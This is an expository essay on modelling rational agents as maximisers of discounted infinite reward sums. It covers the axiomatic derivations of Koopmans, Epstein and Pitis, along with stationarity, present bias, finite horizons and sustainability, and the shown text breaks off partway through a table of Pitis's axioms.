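# Infinite sums of future rewards as a model of rational agents

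## What the model says about an agent

Economists, game theorists and reinforcement learning researchers (computer scientists who study programs that learn from numerical feedback) often model a rational agent as one that maximises a sum of rewards over infinitely many future time steps. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. The agent may be a consumer deciding how much to save, a government planning its investments, a player in a long-running game or a robot.

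### Rewards, policies and the discounted sum

The model divides time into steps, such as days, years or moves in a game. At each step the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good that step is for it. A negative reward means the step is bad for the agent. Economists usually call this number one-period utility and treat it as a function of what a person consumes in the period. The sequence of rewards is the agent's reward stream. The agent chooses a policy, a rule that fixes what it does after each possible history, and the policy and chance together determine its reward stream.

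To compare streams the agent needs a single number for each. The usual choice is the discounted sum:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here V is the total, r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its size, a reward two steps away for 81 per cent and a reward ten steps away for about 35 per cent. Economists often quote a discount rate ρ instead, with γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11 per cent per step.

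An agent's planning horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards it counts. The formula above has no last term, so the horizon is infinite. An agent with a horizon of 25 steps would count only the first 25 rewards. If the agent is unsure which stream a policy will produce, it averages V over the possible streams, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the policy with the highest average.

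The formula does not explain why later rewards should count for less. Economists have traditionally cited impatience. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey of planning methods for artificial agents, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) mention two other reasons, that an early reward may earn interest and that the process may break down before a late one arrives. They add that a modeller should check whether discounting suits the problem.

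### Infinite streams and finite totals

Three things here can be infinite, and they are easy to confuse: the number of rewards in the stream, the number of rewards the agent adds up, and the total. An agent with a horizon of 25 steps adds up only 25 rewards, even if the stream is endless. An agent can also add up infinitely many rewards and get a finite total.

If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.9, its total discounted reward is V = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which converges. Everything after the first term is the same sum multiplied by 0.9, so V = 1 + 0.9V, which gives V = 10. The first ten steps contribute about 6.5 of that and the first fifty about 9.95, so all later steps together add about 0.05. In general, with a discount factor of γ, a constant reward of r totals r/(1 − γ), and a stream whose rewards never exceed r cannot total more than that.

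Without discounting, the constant stream has no finite total, but some other streams do. A stream that pays 2 for ten steps and nothing afterwards has infinitely many entries, nearly all of them zero, and totals 20. Showing that the total is finite does not answer the objection that a finite universe has no room for infinitely many rewards, because that objection is about the number of entries.

Stream A gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and stream B gives a reward of 2 per step for ten steps. Which should the agent prefer?

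| How the agent counts | Total of A | Total of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, no discounting | 10 | 20 | B |
| 25 steps, no discounting | 25 | 20 | A |
| Infinite horizon, γ = 0.9 | 10 | about 13.0 | B |
| Infinite horizon, γ = 0.99 | 100 | about 19.1 | A |

Without discounting, the two reward streams tie at a horizon of 20 steps. With an infinite horizon, they tie at a discount factor of about 0.933, where the first ten steps carry half of the total weight. An infinite horizon therefore does not by itself make an agent far-sighted. An agent with an infinite horizon and a discount factor of 0.9 makes the same choice as the ten-step planner, because nearly two thirds of the weight falls on the first ten steps.

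Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, measures how far ahead an agent looks by its effective horizon, the number of steps after which no more than half of the total weight remains. It is 7 steps for a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 69 steps for 0.99. Choosing γ therefore means choosing a time-scale, so Hutter calls it an illusion that the discounted sum avoids an arbitrary choice of lifetime or horizon. Whatever time-scale is chosen, some tasks need a longer one. For example, an effective horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess.

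The size of V means little on its own. Hutter multiplies the sum by (1 − γ), so that when γ = 0.9, a constant reward of 1 totals 1 instead of 10. For a given γ, this scaling doesn't change how any two reward streams rank.

### Why expected utility is not enough

It would be convenient if rationality itself dictated the sum, and readers who know some decision theory may suppose that it does. The result they are likely to have in mind is the theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with given probabilities. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, a computer-checked proof of the theorem, starts from four axioms:

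- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in the ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if the agent mixes X and Y with the same third lottery in the same proportion, the ranking of the two does not change.

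An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries as though each outcome had a numerical utility and each lottery were worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018) note in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* that the axioms are necessary as well as sufficient for such a utility function to exist.

If the outcomes in a lottery are entire lives, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assigns a number to each life but gives no formula for calculating that number from the life's individual years. Someone who judges a life by its worst year and maximises the expected quality of that year satisfies all four axioms without ever adding the value of one year to that of another. Expected utility is a sum over possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, so summing rewards over time, weighted by powers of γ, requires further assumptions.

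One of those assumptions is easily confused with the independence axiom, which it resembles. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of the economic and psychological evidence, explain that the axiom for lotteries concerns outcomes that could have happened but did not, while the assumption about time concerns outcomes that the person experiences at different times. In their example, the assumption implies that a choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight should not depend on where the person ate last night. This is much harder to accept than the axiom for lotteries, because the person actually ate last night's dinner.

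Boutilier and colleagues meet the same difficulty in engineering. Their running example is an office robot that fetches coffee and delivers mail. Suppose its owner wants mail never to wait more than ten minutes. If the description of the office records only whether mail is present, a reward attached to each momentary state cannot express that wish. The designer can fix this by adding the waiting time to the description, which lets additive rewards express the wish but makes the model larger and clumsier. I think this is a real defence of additivity, because it shows that some apparent violations are gaps in the description. But it also makes the assumption harder to test, since almost any pattern of preference can be made to fit if the description of each step is rich enough.

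### From a theory of saving to reinforcement learning

Sums over an endless future entered economics through *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), in which Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician and philosopher, tried to determine how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed a community that lasts forever, with a constant population and unchanging tastes, and he assumed that enjoyments and sacrifices at different times could be calculated separately and added. For ethical reasons, his main argument did not discount later enjoyments.

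In the second part of the article, Ramsey introduced a constant discount rate and also considered a person who lives for a fixed number of years. Such a person saves less than an immortal would, so the length of the horizon affected behaviour in the model from the beginning. If the life is long enough, and the person means to leave heirs more than the starting capital, the person first saves and then does what Ramsey called "splashing".

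Ramsey's article "A Mathematical Theory of Saving" persuaded few of his Cambridge colleagues, and according to *Ramsey's theory of National Saving* (Gaspard, 2009), it was forgotten for about thirty-five years. Attanasio, in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, connects it to the later theory of optimal economic growth and to the standard account of how individuals spread consumption over a lifetime.

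The discounted formula that economists now treat as standard has a separate origin in Paul Samuelson's 1937 article "A Note on Measurement of Utility". A shopper's purchases reveal which of two baskets she prefers but not by how much, and Samuelson wanted a way to measure the difference. He imagined giving a person a sum of money to spend over a period, with interest on whatever remained unspent. If the person maximises total utility over the period, discounted at a constant rate, the timing of the spending reveals the shape of the utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, concludes that the theory of choice over time was a by-product of this procedure. The infinite horizon did not come from Samuelson, whose sum ran only to a fixed end date.

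An agent that adds up rewards over time needs rewards that measure how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. If a bad day counts 0, a middling day 1 and a good day 3, then one good day and one bad day total 3, which is more than the 2 from two middling days. If a good day counts 1.5 instead, the three kinds of day keep the same order, but the good day and the bad day now total only 1.5, which is less than the 2 from two middling days.

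Samuelson doubted that people satisfy the conditions he had set. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that a person maximises a sum of this form, and he denied any connection between utility in his model and welfare. Economists still adopted the formula, both to describe behaviour and to judge public policy. Frederick and colleagues attribute its success to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, not to evidence that it was true. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived the sum from axioms, which added to its authority.

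Engineers and computer scientists had a more practical reason to use the discounted sum. Boutilier and colleagues trace its use in their field to Richard Bellman (1957) and Ronald Howard (1960), who worked on dynamic programming, a family of methods that break a long decision problem into one-step problems. If such a problem has no end, the undiscounted total may grow without bound, and then any policy can look arbitrarily good or bad if it runs for long enough. A discount factor below 1 keeps the totals finite as long as the rewards are bounded. Reinforcement learning adopted the same sum, and Hutter calls it the standard solution and cites Samuelson's note for it. But the meaning of the reward changed. Samuelson wanted to infer utilities from a person's choices, whereas in reinforcement learning the environment supplies the rewards and the researcher looks for choices that earn a lot of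 them.

### Three claims that the model can make

Someone who models an agent as maximizing a discounted sum of future rewards may be making any of three claims, which need different support: that agents do behave this way, that rational agents must, or only that it is useful to pretend they do.

The model describes people poorly. Frederick and colleagues report that researchers have tested virtually every assumption behind it and found that each fails in at least some situations. These failures also bear on the claim about rationality, because people who depart from the model often see no mistake in what they did, even on reflection. By contrast, people tend to regard many well-known violations of expected-utility theory as errors. A defender can fairly reply that people may be wrong about what rationality requires, but the defender then needs an argument that derives the sum from principles.

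The claim of usefulness doesn't need such an argument, but it does need some assurance that the simplification doesn't change the answer. Streams A and B show how it can. An agent that will exist for exactly ten steps, and has no reason to discount rewards within them, does better with B. If a modeller gives this agent an infinite horizon, it still chooses B with a discount factor of 0.9, but with a factor of 0.99 it chooses A and gets only half the reward it could have had.

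No actual person, firm or machine can count on infinitely many rewards. Does rationality nonetheless require an infinite sum? If not, when can a modeller treat a finite-lived agent as if it would live forever and still correctly identify its best choices?

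## The axioms behind the discounted sum

The best argument that rationality requires the discounted sum starts with an agent that has no rewards, only a ranking of whole futures. A theorem shows that if this ranking meets a few conditions, the agent acts as if it assigned a reward to every step and maximised the discounted sum. Anyone who rejects the sum must therefore reject one of the conditions.

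Koopmans (1960) proved a theorem of this kind in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, and he revised his conditions in 1972. He never specified which streams the agent had to rank, and his conditions implied that utility is bounded, which he did not intend. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) corrected both faults in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, and the conditions below are theirs.

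### Seven conditions on a ranking

The theorem is about streams of outcomes, and rewards appear only in its conclusion. An outcome is whatever happens to the agent in one step, such as what a person eats that day.

In the table, a, b, c and d are single outcomes, while x, y and z are whole streams, with x = (x₀, x₁, x₂, …). The stream (a, x) is a followed by x, which is delayed by one step. "b forever" is the constant stream (b, b, b, …), and x[T]b is the first T outcomes of x followed by b forever. The sign ≽ means "is at least as good as", ≻ means "is better than" and ∼ means "is exactly as good as".

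| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ordering | The agent can compare any two streams, and its comparisons are transitive. | x ≽ y or y ≽ x; if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z |
| Sensitivity | What happens in the first step sometimes matters. | (a, x) ≻ (b, x) for some a, b and x |
| Continuity | Among streams that are constant after step T, small changes in outcomes never make the ranking jump. | For each T, ≽ is continuous on the streams x[T]b |
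| Constant-equivalence | Every stream is exactly as good as some constant stream. | For each x there is an a with x ∼ a forever |
| Tail robustness | A sufficiently distant part of a stream cannot reverse a strict preference. | If x ≻ b forever, then x[T]b ≻ b forever for every large enough T; likewise with ≺ |
| Independence of early trade-offs | Trade-offs between the first two steps do not depend on what comes later. | (a, b, x) ≽ (c, d, x) if and only if (a, b, y) ≽ (c, d, y) |
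| Stationarity | Removing a shared first outcome, and moving everything else one step earlier, leaves the ranking unchanged. | (a, x) ≽ (a, y) if and only if x ≽ y |

The theorem assumes that outcomes vary smoothly, as quantities of food do, and that the agent can rank at least every stream that eventually becomes constant. The agent's ranking then meets all seven conditions if and only if there is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a continuous one-period utility u that is not the same for every outcome, such that the agent always prefers the stream with the higher

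V(x) = u(x₀) + γu(x₁) + γ²u(x₂) + …

The values of u are the agent's rewards. The ranking determines γ exactly, and it determines u except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale.

The theorem holds in both directions, so it is inconsistent to accept the sum and reject any of the conditions. Most of the dispute is about independence of early trade-offs, stationarity and tail robustness.

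### How the sum follows

A group of steps is separable if the agent's ranking of outcomes in those steps does not depend on what happens in the other steps. Independence of early trade-offs makes the first two steps separable. Stationarity means that putting the same outcome in front of two streams does not change how they rank, so the second and third steps are separable too, then the third and fourth, and so on. It also makes the steps after any given point separable from the steps before it.

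These groups overlap, and the economist William Gorman proved in 1968 that such overlaps have a strong consequence. If the ranking is continuous and at least three steps matter, every group of steps is separable, and a sum represents the ranking:

V₀(x₀) + V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + …

If a stream becomes constant, a single final term covers the constant part. At this stage, each step has its own utility function, and these functions can be unrelated. For example, the agent could like cake on Mondays and hate it on Tuesdays.

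Stationarity removes that freedom. Delaying two streams by one step, behind the same first outcome, doesn't change their ranking. After the delay, V₁ applies to the outcomes that V₀ applied to before, V₂ applies to those that V₁ applied to, and so on. Two sums of this kind that represent the same ranking can differ only in their zero and unit. Once the zero is fixed, V₁ must therefore be some multiple γ of V₀, V₂ must be the same multiple of V₁, and so on. If we write u for V₀, the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on, but so far γ could be any positive number.

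Constant streams show that γ cannot be 1. Let R(a) be the value of receiving a forever. That stream is one a followed by a forever, so R(a) = u(a) + γR(a). If γ were 1, u(a) would be zero for every outcome a, and no single outcome would affect a stream's value, which contradicts sensitivity. Therefore γ ≠ 1, and R(a) = u(a)/(1 − γ).

Bleichrodt and colleagues use an agent that eats cake or bread to illustrate what goes wrong when γ is above 1. Suppose that γ = 2, a day with cake has a utility of 1 and a day with bread has a utility of 0. Bread forever is worth 0 and cake forever is worth 1/(1 − 2) = −1, so the agent prefers bread forever. But cake for T days followed by bread forever is worth 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵀ⁻¹ = 2ᵀ − 1, which is positive, so the agent prefers any finite run of cake followed by bread to bread forever. Under tail robustness, if bread forever is better than cake forever,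 it must also be better than a long enough run of cake followed by bread. The agent's preferences violate this, so γ must be below 1.

The last case is streams that never become constant. Constant-equivalence implies that any such stream x is exactly as good as some outcome a forever. Let b be any outcome slightly worse than a. Tail robustness implies that x[T]b is better than b forever when T is large enough, so the discounted sum of x cannot be lower than the value of b forever. The same reasoning shows that the sum cannot be higher than the value of any outcome slightly better than a forever. The sum for x therefore equals the value of a forever.

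### Impatience as a conclusion

The agent prefers to get better rewards earlier, although none of the seven conditions includes this preference. If it likes a more than b, and γ is below 1, it would rather have a today and b tomorrow than the reverse. Koopmans presented as his main result that simple postulates about an endless future imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. Fonseca explains in *The Koopmans Axiomatization* that economists wanted such a derivation because, if impatience were only a taste, like a taste in toothpaste, it would be hard to see why everybody should have it.

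The conditions do not determine how impatient the agent should be. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) reproduces figures that show how much the discount rate matters. For a dollar invested now to be better than a dollar spent now, it must return about $16 after 200 periods if the discount rate is 1.4 per cent per period, and about $206 if the rate is 2.7 per cent.

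A critic would be partly right to suspect that tail robustness assumes impatience, since it limits the influence of the distant future. But Bleichrodt and colleagues show that a milder condition, monotonicity, can replace it if the outcomes in every stream stay between a fixed best and worst. Monotonicity requires that a stream that is at least as good as another at every step is at least as good overall, and strictly better if it is better at any step. Few people would reject this condition, and it is enough to rule out a γ above 1. Ruling out γ = 1 depends instead on requiring that cake forever and bread forever both have a place on one numerical scale. An agent that gives all periods equal weight cannot meet this requirement. Lauwers recounts that Koopmans himself nevertheless preferred equal weights on ethical grounds.

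### Habits, variety and recursive utility

Separability is the easiest premise to attack. The economist John Hicks objected in 1965 that consumption in neighbouring periods is complementary. As Becker and Boyd explain his point in *Recursive Utility* (2002), what a person would give up now for more consumption at a later date should depend on what she plans to consume just before and after that date. For example, someone saving for a feast next month should care whether she will be feasting all that week anyway. According to Lauwers, Koopmans regarded the assumption as a way to make the investigation easier. He did not defend it as realistic.

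Adding up period utilities also has odd consequences for economic models. Becker and Boyd point out that a consumer with a fixed discount factor who faces a fixed interest rate will try to save or borrow without limit, unless the interest rate equals her discount rate. In an economy with many such households, the most patient one ends up owning all the capital. The others spend their wages servicing their debts and consume nothing.

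Koopmans's 1960 article already contained a more general model. If an agent's ranking is continuous, sensitive and stationary, and if its ranking of present outcomes does not depend on the future, its utility has the recursive form

V(x) = W(u(x₀), V(x₁, x₂, …))

The function W, which economists call the aggregator, combines the utility of the present step with the value of everything after it. The discounted sum is the special case in which W adds the present utility to γ times the later value, so V(x) = u(x₀) + γV(x₁, x₂, …). Other aggregators let the agent's impatience depend on how much it consumes.

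Becker and Boyd give an example from the economists Epstein and Hynes, in which a reward of u₀ today multiplies the weight of everything later by e^(−u₀). The value of a stream of rewards is

V = −(e^(−u₀) + e^(−u₀−u₁) + e^(−u₀−u₁−u₂) + …)

Suppose the agent can choose a reward of 2 today and 0 tomorrow, or 1 today and 2 tomorrow. If every later reward is 1, the values of the two options are about −0.35 and −0.45, so the agent chooses the first. If every later reward is 0.4, the values are about −0.55 and −0.52, so it chooses the second. The trade-off between today and tomorrow depends on later rewards, which violates independence of early trade-offs, but stationarity still holds.

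Recursive utility therefore answers part of Hicks's objection, but it does not allow for habits. The agent's ranking of future streams still cannot depend on what it has already consumed. This rules out a diner who wants Thai food tonight because she ate Italian food last night, or a smoker whose craving today depends on yesterday's cigarettes.

A modeller can bring them back in by adding detail to the description of each step, as the designer of the office robot did with the waiting time of the mail. The outcome "Thai food" becomes "Thai food after Italian food". This keeps the formula but weakens the argument for it. The theorem requires the agent to rank every sequence of outcomes that ends in a constant stream, including "Thai food after Italian food" every night forever, which is impossible. The modeller may still find the sum useful, but can no longer claim that the seven conditions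 imply it.

### Ageing and present bias

Stationarity requires the agent to rank futures that begin in forty years as it would if they began today. A woman of forty may reasonably violate this axiom by preferring mountaineering to gardening for the coming year, but gardening to mountaineering for the year when she is eighty.

A defender of constant discounting can let utility change with age and keep the same discount weights. Webb, an economist at the University of Manchester, identifies conditions on trade-offs between dates that justify a constant discount rate whether or not utility changes over time. But letting utility change means giving up stationarity and the single reward function that applies at every step.

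Another violation, which economists call present bias, is unrelated to ageing. Many people prefer a small reward now to a larger one tomorrow but reverse the preference when both rewards are delayed by a month. Economists often model this with the weights 1, βγ, βγ², βγ³ and so on, where β is an extra factor below 1 that applies to every reward except the present one. If rewards are measured in dollars, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.99 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth about $87 now, so the agent takes $100 today. But the agent prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because β then reduces both payments by the same factor.

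*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) suggests that a slightly weaker form of stationarity would not easily accommodate present-biased people. The paper considers agents whose discount weights fall steadily towards zero, and it allows them to depart from stationarity, by more for near dates than for distant ones. Even so, their weights must be exactly 1, γ, γ² and so on. A present-biased agent's weights do not have this form, so the agent violates even the relaxed condition.

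### Stationarity and time consistency

Present bias may look irrational because it leads people to abandon their own plans. A present-biased person who today prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days will take the $100 on day 30 if her attitude to delay has not changed. Her behaviour is time-inconsistent, because she abandons the choice she judged best without having learned anything new. Stationarity is a different condition from time consistency, so this example does not show that rationality requires stationarity. Stationarity concerns the comparisons an agent makes at one date, while time consistency concerns whether its comparisons at different dates agree.

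In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) proves that any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. Time invariance requires the agent to judge the timing of payments only by how far away they are from the date of judgement. Suppose an agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow. If its preferences are time-invariant, then in 30 days it will prefer $100 that day to $110 the day after. If it is also time-consistent, it must rank those two payments the same way today, so it prefers $100 in 30 days to $110 in 31 days, as stationarity requires.

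An argument from time consistency to stationarity therefore works only for agents with time-invariant preferences. The woman who expects to prefer gardening at eighty doesn't have them. She violates stationarity but is still time consistent, because at eighty she will agree with the plan she made at forty. This justification for violating stationarity is weaker for an institution that does not age.

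The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* has an example in which nobody ages. A person likes wine now and then but not every day. She had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so she would like some today. She knows she will have wine in nine days, so she would rather have none in ten. This violates stationarity, yet on the tenth day she will still prefer to go without. The post attributes the violation to time invariance, which ignores what happens on the surrounding days. It also disputes Halevy's statement that he assumes no separability, because comparing payments at two dates without specifying what happens on the days around them already assumes that those days don't matter. This objection seems correct, and in the wine example stationarity fails because the person's preferences are not separable across days.

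Halevy also tested how often the conditions hold together. First-year students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 at an earlier date and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and made similar choices for sums around $10. At the first session, the earlier date was either that day or four weeks away. Four weeks later, the students chose again between payment that day and payment a week later. A student's choices were stationary if she chose the same way for the immediate and distant dates at the first session, and time-consistent if her first-session choices for the distant dates matched the ones she made when those dates arrived.

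More than half of the 117 students analyzed in the main experiment were time-consistent, but only three quarters of these made stationary choices. About half of the students who were not time-consistent made stationary choices, so present bias cannot explain why they changed their minds. Both sets of choices had an equal chance of determining the payment, so a cautious student might have repeated her earlier choices just to hedge. Halevy therefore ran the experiment again with 59 other students, who were paid according to their later choices only, and found much the same pattern. Still, the students chose between dated sums of money, which they could spend at some other time. As Halevy notes, a student who is unexpectedly short of cash may change her mind for that reason alone.

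### Caring about the distant future

Tail robustness fails most plainly for an agent that cares only about a stream's long-run behavior. Becker and Boyd discuss an agent that ranks streams by long-run average consumption. It prefers 1 forever to 0 forever, but it is indifferent between 0 forever and a stream that gives 1 for a million years and 0 afterwards. Its ranking depends only on the tail, however late the tail starts. This agent also violates sensitivity, since the first step never affects its ranking, and few people would accept that as a model of rational choice.

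A more serious challenge comes from people who care about the present but will not let it override the far future. Lauwers describes an economy that depends on a forest. If n generations live frugally, with a utility of 0.1 each, the next n generations can cut down as many trees as they like and have a utility of 1 each. After that the forest is gone, and utility is 0 forever. Alternatively, every generation can cut at a sustainable rate and have a utility of 0.25.

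With Hutter's scaling by (1 − γ), the sustainable plan scores 0.25 and the best destructive plan about 0.30, so the discounted sum ranks destroying the forest above sustaining it. Raising γ makes the agent more patient but only delays the destruction. The best plan exhausts the forest after 158 generations if γ is 0.99 and after about 1,600 if γ is 0.999.

In the 1990s, the economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a rule that adds a term for the stream's long-run level to the discounted sum. If that term has enough weight, the rule favors the sustainable plan, but it violates tail robustness. Let b be the sustainable outcome, let γ be 0.99, and let x be a stream that gives 1 for a thousand generations and 0 afterwards. With a heavy long-run term, b forever is better than x. But for every T, x[T]b eventually returns to the sustainable level, so its long-run term equals that of b forever. When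 T is above a thousand, the high rewards of the early generations then make x[T]b better than b forever.

Someone who rejects tail robustness for the sake of the forest and adopts Chichilnisky's rule also gives up stationarity. Delaying two streams by one step shrinks the difference between their discounted sums but not the difference between their long-run levels, so the ranking can flip. If each generation applies the rule afresh from its own date, it may undo the previous generation's plans.

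### What a finite life changes

The theorem's stationarity condition relies on the infinite horizon. An endless stream is still endless after its first outcome is removed, so one ranking can compare streams before and after the removal. A ten-step stream would become a nine-step stream, which a ranking of ten-step streams does not cover, so stationarity as Koopmans stated it has no meaning for an agent with a finite life.

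One solution is to keep the number of steps fixed. Anchugina (2015), in *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, moves the shared outcome from the first place to the last. Her condition is that

(a, x₁, …, xₙ) ≽ (a, y₁, …, yₙ) if and only if (x₁, …, xₙ, a) ≽ (y₁, …, yₙ, a)

She derives a sum of period utilities from axioms about lotteries, and the new condition then makes each weight a fixed multiple γ of the one before, much as in the infinite case. But the condition does not determine whether γ is above or below 1. She has to add a separate impatience axiom, which requires that a better outcome followed by a worse one be preferred to the same two outcomes in reverse order. For infinite streams, a convergence condition ensures that γ is below 1. Her version of stationarity also faces a new objection, because it implies that moving a shared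 outcome from first to last does not change which sequence is preferred, and people who care how a life ends may disagree.

A finite-lived agent poses a further problem because it has fewer steps ahead of it every day. Peitler (2023), in *Axiomatizing Preferences over Varying Time Horizons*, gives the agent a separate ranking after each possible history. Imposing conditions like Anchugina's on each ranking separately is not enough. The agent would maximise a discounted sum at each date, but it could use a discount factor of 0.9 at age thirty and 0.5 at sixty, and its utility function could change too. A modeller also cannot simply carry over axioms from the infinite case. Peitler translates one such set, Larry Epstein's from 1983, and finds that the agent could then rank the same outcomes differently at each date.

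Peitler connects the rankings with two conditions. Constancy requires that the agent's choices not depend on its history or on how many steps follow the ones it is choosing for. Consistency requires the agent to rank two continuations the same way before and after it receives the outcome that precedes them. If the agent lives for at least three steps and cares about the order of outcomes, these conditions imply that it uses a discounted sum with the same γ and the same u at every date. If it does not care about order, it either adds its period utilities without discounting or multiplies them. Like Anchugina, Peitler assumes that the agent maximises expected utility when outcomes are uncertain.

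One clear advantage of the finite version is that u simply represents the agent's preferences in the last step, where it chooses between single outcomes with no future to consider. Its disadvantage is that it assumes Constancy, which requires a person to choose for the coming year in the same way whether she has fifty years left or two. This rules out the effects of ageing as firmly as Koopmans's stationarity does.

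A discounted sum therefore does not require an infinite horizon, but proving that γ is below 1 does. Peitler's conditions allow any positive γ except 1. Consider a person with three dinners left, with utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and a γ of 1.2. If she saves the best dinner for last, her total is 1 + 2.4 + 4.32 = 7.72. If she eats it first, her total is 3 + 2.4 + 1.44 = 6.84. She therefore prefers to save the best for last, and this preference violates none of Peitler's conditions. If the dinners never ended, the same γ would make her prefer bread forever to cake forever, even though cake has the higher utility.

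## Deriving the sum when outcomes are uncertain

Koopmans's conditions concern streams that the agent can foresee. Most agents choose between policies whose results depend partly on chance, so they have to rank lotteries over streams. This makes the sum easier to derive, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms already give each possible future a utility. The remaining step is to find when that utility can be written as a sum of rewards.

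### Utility over whole histories

A history is the record of everything an agent observes and does. If the agent's ranking of lotteries over histories satisfies the four axioms, each history has a utility, and that utility is trivially a sum of rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that the reward for a step can be how much the step raises the utility of the history so far. If a history is worth 5 after three days and 7 after four, the fourth day's reward is 2. These rewards add up to the right total whatever the agent's preferences are, but each of them may depend on the entire past.

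Utility over histories does not restrict behaviour either. Suppose a man walks in circles and touches every third lamp post. If every history in which he keeps to this habit has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0, he maximises expected utility. A similar utility function can be constructed for any policy, so critics object that expected-utility theory can rationalise any behaviour once utility ranges over complete histories. A defender can reply that a utility function explains behaviour only when it is simpler than a list of the agent's actions, but none of the four axioms requires simplicity.

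The discounted sum does restrict behaviour, because the same reward function has to apply at every step. Suppose the reward depends only on the agent's present state and action, and these also determine the probabilities of what happens next. Then at least one best policy chooses actions using only the present state. If an agent following a best policy turns left at a junction on some days and right on others, in the same state, it must be indifferent between the two. A modeller can still avoid this restriction, as before, by adding detail to the state, such as the day of the week.

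### Risk independence

Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, carried Koopmans's approach over to lotteries. His agent ranks lotteries over endless consumption streams, with consumption in each period between zero and a fixed maximum. He makes four assumptions:

- The agent prefers some stream to some other stream.
- For at least one consumption level, putting that level in front of two lotteries leaves their ranking unchanged. This is a form of stationarity.
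- The future is risk independent of the past: the agent's ranking of lotteries over later consumption does not depend on what it consumes first.
- The agent has a continuous von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

Risk independence does most of the work. Let U(c, y) be the utility of consuming c now and the stream y afterwards. Whatever c is, the agent ranks lotteries over y in the same order, and stationarity makes this the order it would use if y began today. Two von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions that represent the same ranking can differ only in their zero and unit, so

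U(c, y) = v(c) + B(c)U(y)

The shift v(c) acts as the reward for the first period, and the change of unit B(c) acts as a discount factor that may depend on what the agent consumes. Without lotteries, similar premises gave only Koopmans's recursive form, whose aggregator could combine present and future in many other ways.

B(c) must be below 1 because utility is continuous. If B(c) were above 1 for some c, repeatedly putting c in front of two streams with different utilities would widen the gap between their utilities without limit. This is impossible because a continuous utility function on these streams has a highest and a lowest value. If B(c) were 1, the equation for c forever would make v(c) zero, so any number of periods of c followed by y would be as good as y. As the number of periods grows, these streams approach c forever, so by continuity every stream y would be as good as c forever,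 which contradicts the first assumption.

This result about impatience is stronger than Koopmans's, which covered only certain classes of streams. Lotteries matter here because an agent that ranks them makes many more comparisons, each of which constrains its utility function. Epstein sees the result as demonstrating the common view that uncertainty contributes to impatience. However, the theorem does not imply that a riskier world would make the agent less patient, and the agent does not discount later consumption for fear that it will never arrive.

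To get the ordinary discounted sum, Epstein adds a fifth assumption, that the agent's ranking of lotteries over the first two periods does not depend on later consumption. B(c) is then the same for every c. This assumption commits the agent to a particular attitude towards risks that span several periods. Suppose one gamble gives two good years if a coin lands heads and two bad years if it lands tails. A second gamble gives a good year followed by a bad one on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each year has an even chance of being good in both gambles, so an agent that maximises an expected discounted sum is indifferent between them. Many people would prefer the second because it guarantees one good year.

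The formula from Epstein and Hynes allows that preference. In it, a reward of u₀ multiplies the weight of everything later by e^(−u₀). If a good year has a reward of 2, a bad year 0.5 and every later year 1, the first gamble is worth about −0.68 and the second about −0.50. This agent doesn't seem irrational, so the fifth assumption is hard to defend as a requirement of rationality.

### Discount factors that vary with the action

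Silviu Pitis, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, asked the same question about reinforcement learning agents, whose actions move them from one state to another. In the framework that Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes, the agent ranks lotteries over prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy, and its value does not depend on what happened before the starting state. There are seven axioms:

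| Axiom | What it requires | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4: the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms | A consistent ranking of lotteries over prospects | A utility for every prospect |
| 5: Irrelevance of unrealizable actions | Two policies that lead to the same behaviour from a state are equally good there | Plans for situations that cannot arise make no difference |
| 6: Dynamic consistency | The agent ranks plans for the next step onwards the same way before and after its present action | Utility splits into a reward and a multiple of later utility |
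| 7: Horizon continuity | If the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows | Later rewards eventually lose their weight |

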